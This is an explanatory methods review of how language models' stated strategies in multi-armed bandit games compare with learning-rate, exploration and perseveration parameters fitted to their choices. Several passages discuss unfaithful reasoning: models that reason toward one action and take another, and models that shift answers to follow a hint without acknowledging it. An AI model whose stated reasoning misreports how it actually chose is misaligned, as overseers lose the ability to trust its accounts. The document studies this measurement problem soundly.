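# Verbalized strategies versus fitted parameters in language models' sequential choices

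## What is being compared: fitted learning models and a model's own words

In a bandit game, a player repeatedly chooses among a few options, or "arms", and can learn about their payoffs only by choosing them. Psychologists and neuroscientists have long used these games to study how people and animals learn from reward, and researchers now also give them to large language models. A language model that plays one produces two kinds of evidence about how it learns. The first is any text it writes about its strategy, before a choice or when asked. The second is its sequence of choices, to which a researcher can fit a learning model, which is a few equations with adjustable numbers for the speed of learning, the amount of exploration and the tendency to repeat choices.

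The two kinds of evidence can conflict. For example, a model playing a hundred rounds with two arms might repeatedly write that it is "balancing exploration and exploitation", meaning that it tries arms it knows little about while also using the one that has paid best. Suppose its first choice happens to pay, and it then picks the same arm in nearly every remaining round. The fitted parameters would indicate that it almost never gathers information, even though its text describes a player that does.

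Published work covers both the choices and the words in this example, though rarely in one experiment. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) ran DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 through 200 games of 100 rounds per condition. In one condition, each arm gave a reward a quarter of the time. With sampling randomness at its lowest setting, the models chose one arm at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of games. The prompt allowed only a one-token answer, so the models stated no strategies to compare with these choices.

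Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, examined both the reasoning and the choices of five recent models, which proposed batches of chemistry and biology experiments instead of playing a bandit game. A second language model, acting as judge, found talk of exploration in 92% of the reasoning texts. But a choice model fitted to the proposals showed that the reasoning models avoided uncertain candidates, more so than a purely greedy statistical rule did. Still, of the ideas that the judge classed as exploratory, 94% named at least one value that went into the batch. The models tried new things, but the resulting candidates lay close to ones already in the prompt, where there was little left to learn. Akke and colleagues call this a gap between intention and ability, and do not conclude that the models misstated their intentions.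 Their result is one reason not to treat every conflict between a model's words and its fitted parameters as a false report.

### How a language model plays a bandit

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which each arm gives a reward of 1 or 0 with a fixed probability. Its harder setting has five arms. The best arm gives a 1 60% of the time, and the others do so 40% of the time. The player sees only the reward of the arm it chose, so an unlucky start can make it abandon the best arm permanently. Suppose a player tries each arm once and from then on makes the greedy choice, the arm with the highest average so far. If the best arm gives a 0 on its one trial and any other arm gives a 1, the player never returns to the best arm, because that arm's average stays at zero while the other arm's average stays above zero. With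 these probabilities, the first five draws alone cause this in about 35% of games. Exploration means accepting a probably smaller reward now to learn about an arm.

The language model's weights do not change during the game, so it can learn about the arms only from the prompt. Each round, a program sends the model the instructions and the history of choices and rewards, the model replies with an arm, and the program draws a reward and adds it to the history. Wang and colleagues cast the model as a space explorer choosing between two planets and wrote the history in lines such as "In Trial 2, you went to Planet X and found nothing". Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, used coloured buttons, listed each step with its action and reward, and asked for a short piece of reasoning followed by the chosen arm in a fixed format. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025),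 in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, supplied the history as structured data and ended the prompt by either inviting the model to think out loud or telling it not to explain.

These layout details affect the choices. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave GPT-4 a raw history, no hint to explore and no room to reason, it never chose the best arm again after the early rounds in more than 60% of the 500-round games. The only configuration that explored satisfactorily in their experiments was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each arm's average in place of the raw list, and room to reason. Those models are now old, but parameters fitted to a model's choices still describe the model together with its prompt.

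Some relevant studies use tasks related to the bandit. In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) showed the model, during the learning phase, the rewards it would have received from the arms it did not choose, which removes the need to explore. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had models press buttons that gave evidence but no reward, and only a final guess counted towards success.

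### The learning model, term by term

The reference model has two parts. In the first, the player keeps an estimated value Q(a) for each arm a. After choosing arm a and receiving reward r, it updates that arm's value:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

The learning rate α, which lies between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap between the current estimate and the outcome that each update closes. With α = 0.2, a reward of 1 moves Q from 0.5 to 0.6, and a second reward moves it to 0.68. The values of the other arms don't change. At α = 1 the estimate equals the last payoff, while at values near 0 the estimate shifts only after a long run of results.

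The second part turns values into choice probabilities:

P(a) ∝ exp(β[Q(a) + φU(a)] + ρ·[a = last choice])

The probability of choosing each arm is the exponential for that arm divided by the sum of the exponentials for all arms. The last bracket equals 1 for the arm the player chose in the previous round and 0 for the rest.

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly choices follow differences in value. If one of two arms is valued 0.2 higher than the other, β is 5 and the other terms are zero, then β times the difference is 1. The higher-valued arm has weight e¹ ≈ 2.72 and the other has weight e⁰ = 1, so the player chooses the higher-valued arm 73% of the time. At β = 0 the player chooses each arm half the time, and at β = 50 the player chooses the higher-valued arm more than 99.9% of the time.

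Perseveration, ρ, is a tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of its reward. With ρ = 1, if the better arm was also the last choice, its advantage in the exponent grows from 1 to 2 and its probability of being chosen rises from 73% to 88%. If the last choice was the worse arm, the two effects cancel and each arm has a 50% probability. A negative ρ describes a tendency to switch.

The directed exploration parameter, φ, sets the size of a bonus for uncertainty. U(a) measures how little the player knows about arm a, and it is usually larger for arms with few trials. With φ = 0.5, an arm whose U is higher by 0.4 gets an extra bonus of 0.2, enough to offset the lead in the example. A low β also makes the player sometimes choose inferior arms, but at random, whatever their uncertainty. A positive φ with no perseveration and a very high β gives the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which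 picks the arm with the highest sum of average reward and uncertainty bonus.

Fitting means searching for the values of α, β, φ and ρ that make the observed choices most probable. Hayes and colleagues fitted the same update and exponential choice rule to the choices of four language models, with extra terms, including one for favouring the arm listed first in the prompt. Fitting gives parameter values for any sequence of choices, even one produced by a process nothing like these equations.

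The fitted values also depend on which terms the equation includes. Wang and colleagues fitted only a learning rate and an inverse temperature. For the games with equal payoffs, they obtained low learning rates (0.09 to 0.22) and inverse temperatures almost exactly at the upper limit of 5 they set. Their equation had no perseveration term (ρ), so repetition could show up only in those two parameters. They list perseveration among the terms to add.

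Studies also use different conventions. If one study counts a win as 100 points and another counts it as 1, identical choices give the first study a β one hundredth as large. Zhang and colleagues put ρ inside the bracket that β multiplies, so a reader has to multiply their ρ by their β to compare it with the ρ above. They also replace the fixed α with a Kalman filter, whose learning rate falls as uncertainty about an arm shrinks. In their two-armed game, the learning rate is 0.91 after an arm's first reward, 0.48 after its second and 0.32 after its third, so no single learning rate can be compared with a model's description of itself.

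### Where the words come from

A model's stated strategy is the decision rule it describes in words or formulas. The description can come from its reasoning before a choice, its explanation afterward, or its answer to a question about general strategy in a new conversation.

Reasoning written before the choice, or chain of thought, can be part of the computation that produces the choice, because language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and each token depends on all the text before it. In the set-up of Schmied and colleagues, the reasoning and the action form one continuous output, from which a program extracts the action, so the reasoning is an input to the choice. The history is also an input, however, and the model may choose an arm from the history whatever the reasoning contains. Guiomar and colleagues caution that such texts do not necessarily describe the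 algorithm a model applied, and Schmied and colleagues report models that identified the right action in their reasoning and then took a different one.

Zhang and colleagues print three replies to their think-out-loud prompt, and these show how such text relates to the terms of the equation:

- A ChatGPT model noted that machine 1 had paid 21 and 24 and machine 2 only 6, and chose machine 1 for its higher average. Machine 1 was also its last choice, so perseveration leads to the same arm.
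- A DeepSeek model compared an average of 8.5 over two plays with a single payoff of 10 and chose the second machine for its higher average. That machine was also the less familiar one, so directed exploration leads there too.
- A Gemini model computed averages of −7 and −5.67 and still chose the machine with the lower average, on the ground that it had played that one less.

In the Gemini reply, both the stated reason and the choice go against the averages. For the other two replies, a fit would need many more rounds to distinguish the stated rule from alternative rules.

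An explanation written after a choice cannot have caused that choice. The model can compose a sensible reason from the history and its own answer alone, much as an outside reader could. The explanation can still influence later rounds if the researcher leaves it in the prompt.

When researchers ask a model about its general strategy in a fresh conversation, it has no record of its past choices from which to infer that strategy. This makes agreement between its answer and a fitted learning model harder to dismiss. But the answer may only reflect textbook knowledge of how to play a bandit task. Both these answers and explanations after the fact are self-reports, because the model gives them separately from making the choice.

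A model's stated strategy and its choices should come from the same condition, because asking the model to state its strategy can change its behaviour, an effect known as reactivity. In the two-armed game of Zhang and colleagues, directed exploration rose when the models reasoned before answering. If the stated strategy comes from a think-out-loud prompt and the fitted parameters come from a prompt that forbids explanation, the two in effect describe different behaviour.

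### Predicting, describing and causing choices

Saying that a model's report "matches" its behaviour can mean that the report predicts the choices, that it describes the process behind them, or that the words caused them, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Prediction is the easiest to check, and a report can predict well without describing a process. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example that doesn't involve bandit tasks. Models rated how motivated they were to do various tasks, each in a separate session, and in other sessions chose between two tasks and carried one out. The larger the difference in ratings, the more often they chose the higher-rated task. A rating contains no rule for choosing, so this result doesn't show how the models chose. Prediction can also succeed for one part of a report and fail for another. In the study by Akke and colleagues,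 the beliefs the judge extracted from the reasoning correlated at 0.76 with the values the models then selected, but the stated intention to explore did not correlate with how far the selections were from earlier ones.

Describing how a language model chooses takes more evidence than predicting its choices, because different rules often lead to the same choices. In another condition of the experiment by Wang and colleagues, Planet X paid 75% of the time and Planet Y 25%. The models nearly always began with X, and with little sampling randomness they chose it on 95% to 98% of rounds. "I pick the planet with the better average", "I stay where I was" and "I like X" would each have predicted nearly every choice. Only rounds on which the rules disagree can separate them, such as those where the planet with the better average is not the one the model chose last. A fitted learning model has the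 same weakness as a language model's own report here, because it too is supported by how well it predicts choices. Guiomar and colleagues also looked inside one open-weight model and found that its internal activity tracked the round-by-round quantities that their fitted model implied. That is better evidence about process than choices alone, although it is still a correlation.

The question of whether a model's words caused its choice applies mainly to reasoning written before the choice. Answering it requires an intervention that changes the reasoning, keeps the history fixed, and checks whether the choice changes. Knowing whether the words describe the choice accurately is not enough. For example, a model may write that it is exploring, name the arm it chose last time, and then choose that arm because the name is now in the text. In that case the words caused the choice even though the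 description was wrong. Conversely, a model asked in a fresh conversation may correctly describe how it plays, even though that answer had no part in any game.

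## Collecting a verbal report and turning it into predicted choices

To compare a model's stated strategy with its choices, a researcher needs a predicted arm for every round, and a statement such as "I go with what has worked" does not specify one. The researcher has to choose when to ask, word the question, save the answer, translate it into a rule, and apply the rule to the histories the model saw. The match rate is the share of rounds on which the rule correctly predicts the model's choice. An error at any of these steps can lower the match rate, just as a false report would.

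### When to ask

Asking a model for its reasoning before each choice produces one statement per round, based on the history available at that point. Only a statement written before the choice it accompanies can have helped produce that choice, but asking for one risks reactivity, meaning that the request itself changes what the model chooses.

A researcher can have the model make each choice in one token and then immediately ask for its reason, though the model may compose that reason only when asked. Evidence on whether such explanations help predict behaviour is mixed and comes from tasks other than bandits. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), language models called simulators predicted how another model would respond to altered versions of a prompt. Explanations from two Qwen models gave five simulators no consistent advantage over the transcript alone. After the Qwen models were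 trained to explain their own behaviour, their explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because the explanations' specific predictions were often wrong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used a similar test and found useful predictive information in the explanations of every model evaluated. That test included structured records, such as heart-disease data, while the negative result concerned unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. A bandit history looks more like the structured records, which gives some reason for optimism, but a test on a bandit is still needed.

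Asking the model about its strategy once, at the end of the game, takes little compute, and the answer covers the whole strategy. But by then the model's prompt contains the complete record, including which arm was best, so the model can describe the record instead of how it chose. A single answer can also omit a change of strategy. For example, a model that tried every arm in the first five rounds and then kept choosing the same one might describe only the later rounds.

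A model asked about its strategy in a fresh conversation can't see the record of its earlier choices, but its answer may be only textbook advice. One way to check is to ask, in another fresh conversation, how a competent player should play the same game. If the two answers are the same, the self-report may contain nothing specific to that model.

To question the model during or after a game, the researcher can copy the conversation, ask the question in the copy, and then discard the copy. The game continues from the original conversation, so the answer cannot influence later rounds.

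### Wording the question and saving the answer

A question that names a strategy suggests its own answer. A model asked "How did you balance exploration and exploitation?" will probably describe a balance. Naming a strategy before the game can also change the model's choices, as a hint to explore did for GPT-4 in experiments by Krishnamurthy and colleagues. A more neutral request is "Describe how you decide which arm to choose, in enough detail that another player could make the same choices." Follow-up questions can fill gaps, such as what the model does when two arms look equally good.

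The model should also name its chosen arm in a fixed form. The reasoning prompt in *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) instructed the model to think step by step and end with "Therefore, I choose X", so that a program can read the choice without interpreting the reasoning.

The researcher should save the complete reasoning wherever the provider returns it, but some large providers do not. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, users receive only a summary written by a different model. No setting returns the original text, and on recent models even the summary is off by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and returns a summary only on request. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a summary could easily shorten "the average of the last few rewards" to "the average", which is a different rule. Studies that depend on exact wording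 therefore need models that return their full reasoning, as many open-weight models do. Asking a closed model to copy its reasoning into the reply is unreliable, because Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse. The researcher can make a narrower request for a short statement of the rule, but the answer is a self-report.

If the researcher runs a game of many rounds as one continuing conversation and sends back the earlier responses, recent Anthropic models and OpenAI models from GPT-5.6 onward keep their earlier reasoning in context by default. A strategy written in round 3 can then influence the choice in round 30, even if the researcher's log contains only choices and rewards. Sending the history as a single new prompt each round avoids this. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra cannot be tested without reasoning because they reject requests to turn it off.

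### From a statement to a rule

A usable rule has to return an arm for any history, including histories the model never mentioned. In *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning*, Correa, Griffiths and Daw (2024) write each bandit strategy as a small program that specifies a starting memory, a first choice, how to update the memory after each reward, and how to turn the memory into choice probabilities. Their strategies came from a computer search for short, effective programs, not from verbal reports. Writing a report in the same form shows what it leaves out. "I stay with a winner", for example, doesn't specify a first choice or what to do after a loss.

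A language model can translate a verbal report into code that predicts choices. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), which used cooperation games instead of bandits, a model first described a strategy in words, and a second call to the same model turned the description into Python code that maps the game's history to an action. The researchers discarded code that failed their checks and generated it again from the same description, but they kept code that ran even when its strategic logic was wrong. A bandit study needs the same policy, because correcting a poor strategy would change the rule being tested. The translator may also fill gaps in the description with its own assumptions, and a second translation by a person or a different model would show where that happened.

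The table below translates some typical statements, using the reference model from the previous section.

| Statement | Predicted choices | Closest setting in the reference model | What the statement leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I average everything so far" | The arm with the highest mean | A step of 1/n at an arm's nth outcome, in place of a fixed α; high β | What to do about untried arms |
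| "I trust recent results" | The arm that has paid best lately | High fixed α | How recent |
| "I try each arm first" | An early sweep: every arm once before any repeat | A large φ, if untried arms get the largest bonus | Everything after the sweep |
| "I pick the arm I know least about" | The arm with the fewest trials | Very large φ | How to break ties |
| "I repeat after a win and switch after a loss" | Depends only on the last round | With two arms, rewards of 0 or 1 and starting values of 0: α = 1, high β, and a negative ρ smaller in size than β | The first choice |
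| "I stick unless it fails twice" | Repeats until the second failure, then switches | None, because the rule has to remember failures | Whether the failures must be consecutive; which arm comes next |
| "First impressions count most" | The arm with the best early results | None, because a fixed α never gives older outcomes more weight | How fast the weight falls |
| "I balance exploration and exploitation" | None | None | Everything |

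Rules with a memory for failures are not unusual. For a three-armed game with drifting payoffs, the search by Correa and colleagues found a program that counts consecutive losses and abandons an arm only after three. Fitting the reference model to such a player would still produce parameter values, probably including some perseveration, but none would correspond to the count. Other fitted models cover other rows of the table. Guiomar and colleagues, whose button-pressing task had no rewards during sampling, include a memory parameter that is zero when all evidence counts equally and whose sign shows whether recent or early evidence counts most.

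### Averaging everything and trusting recent results

"I average everything so far" and "I trust recent results" can both lead a model to write that an arm "has been paying well", so a researcher has to know where their predictions separate. Averaging uses the same update as the reference model, with a step that shrinks:

Q ← Q + (1/n)(r − Q)

Here n is the number of outcomes from that arm so far. The first outcome replaces the starting value, the second moves the estimate halfway to that outcome, and the twentieth moves it a twentieth of the way. After 20 outcomes, each one contributes 5% of the estimate.

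With a fixed α, the kth most recent outcome has a weight of α(1 − α)^(k−1). At α = 0.2, the most recent outcome contributes 20%, the one before it 16%, and the tenth most recent 0.2 × 0.8⁹, or about 2.7%. The oldest of the 20 contributes 0.3%. The five most recent outcomes together contribute 67%, compared with 25% under averaging.

Suppose arm A paid on its first 12 trials and failed on its next 8, while arm B failed on its first 12 and paid on its next 8. The averages are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so a player who averages picks A. Another player updates each estimate with a fixed learning rate of α = 0.2, starting from 0.5. This player's estimate for A climbs to 0.97 and then falls to 0.16, while the estimate for B ends at 0.84, so this player picks B. Any fixed α above about 0.04 also leads to B, so the researcher does not have to guess what number the model meant by "recent".

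A shorter history can also separate the two rules, but less reliably. If A had three successes and then two failures, and B had three failures and then two successes, the estimates at α = 0.2 would be 0.48 for A and 0.52 for B. At an inverse temperature of 5, a player with those estimates picks B only 56% of the time, compared with 97% after the longer history.

Such histories seldom arise by chance when payoffs are stable, so the researcher has to write them into the prompt. Some human experiments do something similar. Correa and colleagues describe a two-armed task that opens with four forced choices, which fix what each participant knows about the arms. The rounds for A and B can alternate in any order, since neither arm's estimate depends on the other's outcomes. The researcher can show one version of the history that ends on A and another that ends on B, so that a tendency to repeat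 the last choice isn't mistaken for a learning rule. Guiomar and colleagues separated persistence from evidence by disabling up to three of the four buttons on a given round. When a player's favourite is missing, the player has to choose among the others, and that choice reflects what the player has learned about them.

Predictions made from a verbal report also need a baseline. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase test for question answering. A predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and a new question, and guesses the model's answer to it. The predictor then guesses again after seeing the model's explanation, and the researchers attribute any improvement to the explanation. In a bandit task, the baseline predictions could come from a coder who sees the history but not the model's stated strategy, or from the simple rule "repeat the last choice".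 If that rule matches 95% of the model's choices, a stated strategy that matches 90% adds little.

### Coding errors that look like false reports

A program that misreads a transcript can make a model's words and choices appear to conflict when they don't. Yufeng Wang's *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) measured this problem in simulated Texas Hold'em poker, which is not a bandit task. Each of three language models played 200 hands, filling all four seats at the table under four different prompts. One prompt asked the model to think step by step, write its conclusion on a line labelled "DECISION", and then give its action in a machine-readable format.

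Wang compared conclusions with actions in two ways. The first used a naive parser that searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and kept the last one it found. The second read the conclusion from the labelled line.

| Model | Inconsistent, phrase search | Responses the search could read | Inconsistent, explicit label | Responses with a readable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
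| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | not meaningful | 0.7% | 1.4% | 62% |

The phrase search failed because players discuss several actions before settling on one, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger". Models often do the same in bandit tasks, comparing every arm before choosing. DeepSeek-Reasoner returns its reasoning in a separate field, so there was almost no text to search. The Flash-Lite row is probably the fairest comparison. The confidence interval around Haiku's 0.7% (0.4% to 1.2%) is too narrow for the 387 decisions made under the step-by-step prompt, so that figure seems to include decisions from another run.

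The label and the action can also agree easily because the model writes one almost immediately after the other. Yufeng Wang therefore used a separate run to check whether the conclusion followed from the reasoning. The models wrote down their estimated chance of winning, the price of staying in the hand, a decision rule supplied by the prompt, and their decision. Haiku misapplied the rule to its own numbers in 11.3% of the fully readable decisions, and DeepSeek-Reasoner did so in 3.1%. In one case, the rule favored a raise by a wide margin, but Haiku called, giving the hand's "marginal strength" as its reason.

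Hedging of this kind ("marginal strength", "a weak hand") accounted for a consistent bias in Haiku's misapplications, 99.5% of which were too cautious. In a further run, an instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut the misapplication rate from 13.9% to 6.8%. In a bandit study, the coder should therefore record both the arm the model names and the arm its stated rule picks. If the model names one arm and plays another, the researcher should look for a parsing error before concluding anything about the model. If it plays the arm it named but its rule picks a different one, the model's conclusion doesn't follow from its rule.

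Even with better parsing, researchers must decide what a statement has to contain to count as reporting a strategy. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three classifiers to 10,276 reasoning texts from 12 models. In every case the model had changed its answer to a multiple-choice question to match a misleading hint, and each classifier judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The share judged to acknowledge it was 74.4% using a set of text patterns, 82.6% using the same patterns plus a panel of three language models, and 69.7% using Claude Sonnet 4. One model ranked first under the panel method and seventh under Sonnet. Young attributes the gaps mainly to definitions, since some classifiers accept any mention of the hint and others require the answer to depend on it. Researchers coding responses in a bandit task face the same decision when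 a model mentions exploration and then picks an arm for its average reward.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) had a similar difficulty with explanations of moves in a repeated game where players cooperate or defect. Two language models coded 3,195 explanations and agreed 86.6% of the time on whether the player was modelling its opponent. Only one coder required an explicit hypothesis about the opponent's strategy.

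These results support a few precautions:

- Coders should work blind, without seeing the model's choices or fitted parameters. The researcher should remove the line that names the chosen arm before they code the rule.
- Two coders should translate each statement independently, from written definitions with examples. The most useful measure of agreement is how often their two rules pick the same arm over a common set of histories.
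- Statements too vague to predict an arm need their own category, which counts as neither a match nor a mismatch. The researcher should report its size, because a match rate based on half the transcripts may not hold for the rest.

Where the coders still disagree, the researcher can report the match rate under each version, in line with Young's advice to publish a range.

### What think-aloud studies of people add

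Psychologists have long faced the same translation problem with people who think aloud. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated the translation for the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. They asked 640 people to think aloud and had 60 others play without that instruction. Software transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into code that builds a graph of the steps the person considered. A program then checked each graph for errors such as wrong arithmetic and returned faulty ones for correction, up to five times.

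Two of the researchers also coded 50 trials by hand. All seven language models they tried agreed less with the human coders than the humans agreed with each other, although the best came close. Hand-coding all 4,947 usable trials would have taken about 816 hours, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet took under two hours and cost $74. The researchers excluded 1,240 of the original 6,400 trials because the transcripts contained nothing relevant. Some relevant remarks, such as "There has to be some multiplication here", could not be represented in the graph. A bandit rule has the same limitation, because the coder can record only what the format can express.

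Transcripts can also help researchers choose which kind of model to fit. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, used data from 72 people who each made 19 choices between risky options while thinking aloud. The language model Llama 3.1 70B repeatedly proposed formulas for each person's choices and tried to improve on the best one so far. It received only the choices in one condition, and both the choices and the transcripts in the other. Xie and colleagues scored the formulas on ten choices per person that were not in the prompt, using a measure that penalises extra parameters.

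The transcripts improved the average score significantly, though only 59.7% of participants had a better score with them. For 69.4% of participants, the best formula found with transcripts belonged to a different family from the best one found without them. Many of these changes were from formulas that compare the two options' values directly to formulas that first combine gains, losses and probabilities within each option. This supports using verbal reports to suggest candidate models that a researcher might not otherwise fit. The evidence for the change of family is weaker, because Xie and colleagues do not report how often the family changes when the search is repeated on the same data. The search also used the ten held-out choices to select formulas, so the scores are not a clean test on new data.

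In larger datasets, transcripts can predict choices very well. *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* reports that, across 44,038 pairs of transcripts and risky choices, language models reading the transcripts predicted choices better than classic cognitive models and neural networks did. In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, the reasons a language model found in people's reports agreed with their choices in 95% of trials. Neither study used a bandit task. High accuracy is also easier to reach when a report reveals the choice, for instance by ending with "so I'll take the gamble", than when a coder has to extract a rule from one set of rounds and apply it to another.

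Researchers can test the coding method on players whose strategy they know. *Decoding Latent Decision Strategies from Think-Aloud Protocols* did this for choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. Three language models rated each transcript for whether the person was evaluating whole options or comparing them feature by feature. In one experiment, people chose freely, and the ratings reflected individual differences that also appeared in the comparison of fitted models. In the other, people received instructions about strategy, and the resulting shifts showed up in the ratings. In a bandit task, a researcher could instruct a language model to average all outcomes in some games and to follow recent ones in others. The researcher could then confirm from the choices that the model complied, and check whether blind coders can tell the two sets of transcripts apart.

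## Fitting learning rate, exploration and perseveration to the choices

A program written from a language model's stated strategy picks an arm for any history, while fitting the learning model gives parameters such as α = 0.2 or ρ = 1, so the two are hard to compare directly. For example, the rule "I pick the best average so far" contains no perseveration, yet a fit to the choices of a player who follows it can return a large ρ. The researcher can instead have the program play the same task, fit the same learning model to its simulated choices, and compare the resulting parameters with those fitted to the language model's real choices.

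### How a fit turns choices into parameters

For any set of parameters, the learning model assigns a probability to each choice the player made. The simplest kind of fit finds the parameters that maximise the likelihood of the whole sequence, which is the product of these probabilities. Suppose a player picks arm X and gets a reward of 1, picks X again and gets 0, and then picks Y. If both arms start with a value of 0, β is 5 and the model has no other terms, a learning rate of 0.2 gives these choices probabilities of 0.50, 0.73 and 0.31, for a likelihood of 0.113. A learning rate of 0.6 gives 0.50, 0.95 and 0.23, for a likelihood of 0.110, so these three choices barely distinguish between the two learning rates.

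Different parameters can also produce the same behaviour. After a single win from a starting value of 0, the predicted next choice depends only on α times β, so α = 0.1 with β = 5 gives the same prediction as α = 0.5 with β = 1. Only later rounds can distinguish the two pairs, and a player that almost never switches provides few informative rounds.

Because one game holds so little information, Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues each fitted all of a model's runs in a given condition together. In these hierarchical fits, each run has its own parameters, which vary around a group average, and both levels are estimated at once. This pulls each run's estimate towards the group average, most strongly when the run has little data.

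A report about one particular game is best compared with the estimate for that run, although the pull towards the average can make an unusual game look ordinary. An answer about general strategy is best compared with the group average, provided that the runs resemble each other. They mostly did in the two-armed task of Zhang and colleagues, where the directed exploration parameter φ had a standard deviation of 0.85 across people but only 0.06 to 0.50 across runs of a language model.

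Simulation can show whether fitted values are reliable. In a recovery test, researchers simulate choices from known parameters and check whether fitting the model recovers them. In a predictive check, they simulate choices from the fitted model and compare them with the real ones. Guiomar and colleagues ran both on their button-pressing task. Their fit recovered the parameters, although memory was hard to estimate for players that chose almost at random. Across 38 fits to people, language models and an optimal player, the simulated games reproduced losses from poor final guesses (correlation 0.95) better than losses from poor evidence gathering (0.75).

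### A ceiling that may hide perseveration

The experiment by Wang and colleagues shows what a predictive check can reveal. They ran 200 one-token games per condition, and the conditions combined equal arms (25% each) or unequal arms (75% and 25%) with four settings for the randomness of token sampling.

The fitted learning rates rose from 0.09–0.22 with equal arms to 0.17–0.33 with unequal ones. Nearly every group estimate of β was above 4.98, against an imposed limit of 5. The exception was Gemini with unequal arms and the most random sampling, where β fell to 0.93 and the model switched after 51% of its losses and 32% of its wins.

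They conclude that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically. They attribute the ceiling to "genuine over-determinism in policy rather than a boundary-induced distortion", but the switching rates give reason to doubt that explanation.

The test depends on how the fit coded rewards, which the paper does not state. The prompt described a win as 100 gold coins, but the reported totals of about 25 per 100 rounds suggest that a win counted as 1. The fitted β also suggests this. If a win counted as 100, a β of 5 would make switching after an early win almost impossible, so the fit would have needed a β far below its limit to account for the occasional switches in the data. The paper's repository should show which coding the fit used.

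With wins coded as 1, an arm that wins a quarter of the time has an estimated value of about 0.25. If the other arm is still at its starting value of 0, the difference between them is 0.25, and multiplying it by β = 5 gives an exponent of 1.25. The learning model then predicts a switch on 22% of rounds, and more often just after a loss, because the loss has reduced the difference. With the least random sampling, however, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after 3% of losses, and GPT-4.1 after 9%.

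At least three changes to the learning model would bring the predicted rate down to 3%:

- A β of about 14, which the limit of 5 rules out. This player would truthfully report "I always take the better planet".
- A perseveration term of about 2.2, with β still at 5. This player would report "I stay where I was".
- A much lower learning rate for losses than for wins, so that the estimated value of the chosen arm stays near 0.7. This player would report "I don't let a failed trip put me off".

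In *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) fitted language models' choices both with a single learning rate and with separate rates for outcomes better and worse than expected.

The problem is milder when the arms are unequal. A lead of 0.75 implies switching on about 2% of rounds, or 6% just after a loss if α is 0.25. The observed switching rates after a loss, again with the least random sampling, were 1% to 10%.

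An estimate of 4.999 under a limit of 5 therefore means only that β would probably be higher if the limit allowed it. The learning rate is uncertain too, since a fit with a free β or an added ρ could return a different α. Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that adding perseveration, lapses or sensitivity to uncertainty to the model may show whether the ceiling is real or comes from misspecification. In a follow-up from April 2026, they still describe the result as "rigidity at the level of underlying decision processes". The raw switching rates are good evidence of rigid choices, but the fit does not establish which process makes them rigid.

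This affects comparisons between fitted parameters and verbal reports. Suppose one of these models had reported, "I keep going to the same planet whatever happens," which would describe most of its games well. A reader comparing that report with a fit that had a low α, a high β and no ρ might still call it false, because the fitted model describes a player that follows estimated values.

### Fitting the stated strategy too

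To avoid such false conflicts, the researcher can put the stated strategy through the same fit:

1. Run the program written from the report for as many games as the language model played, with the same arms, number of rounds and payoff rules.
2. Fit the same learning model to these choices, with the same starting values, limits and prior assumptions.
3. Repeat with new random draws, and with the second coder's translation of the report, to see how far the simulated parameters vary.
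4. Compare them with the parameters fitted to the real choices.

Here the program plays its own games, unlike in a match-rate calculation, and early luck can lead it to a different arm from the language model's. The two can therefore be compared only on averages over many games.

In the *Online Appendix for "Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans"* (2026), Zhang and colleagues test their choice model by fitting it to the choices of textbook algorithms. These strategies did not come from language models' reports. Each algorithm played a two-armed game of 300 rounds. The table gives φ and ρ in reward points, since β multiplies both.

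| Simulated player | β | φ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: always the best average | 0.70 | 3.3 | 12.5 |
| Greedy, with 10% random choices | 0.11 | −4.5 | 9.5 |
| Greedy, with 50% random choices | 0.06 | −0.7 | 3.0 |
| UCB, exploration constant 1 | 0.84 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| UCB, exploration constant 8 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 6.2 |

The purely greedy player has no habit of repeating choices and gives no bonus for uncertainty, yet its fitted ρ is large and its fitted φ is positive. ρ is probably large because a greedy player keeps choosing the leading arm even when its lead is tiny. A softmax rule (the exponential choice rule of the reference model) predicts frequent switching when values are close, unless something else favours the last choice.

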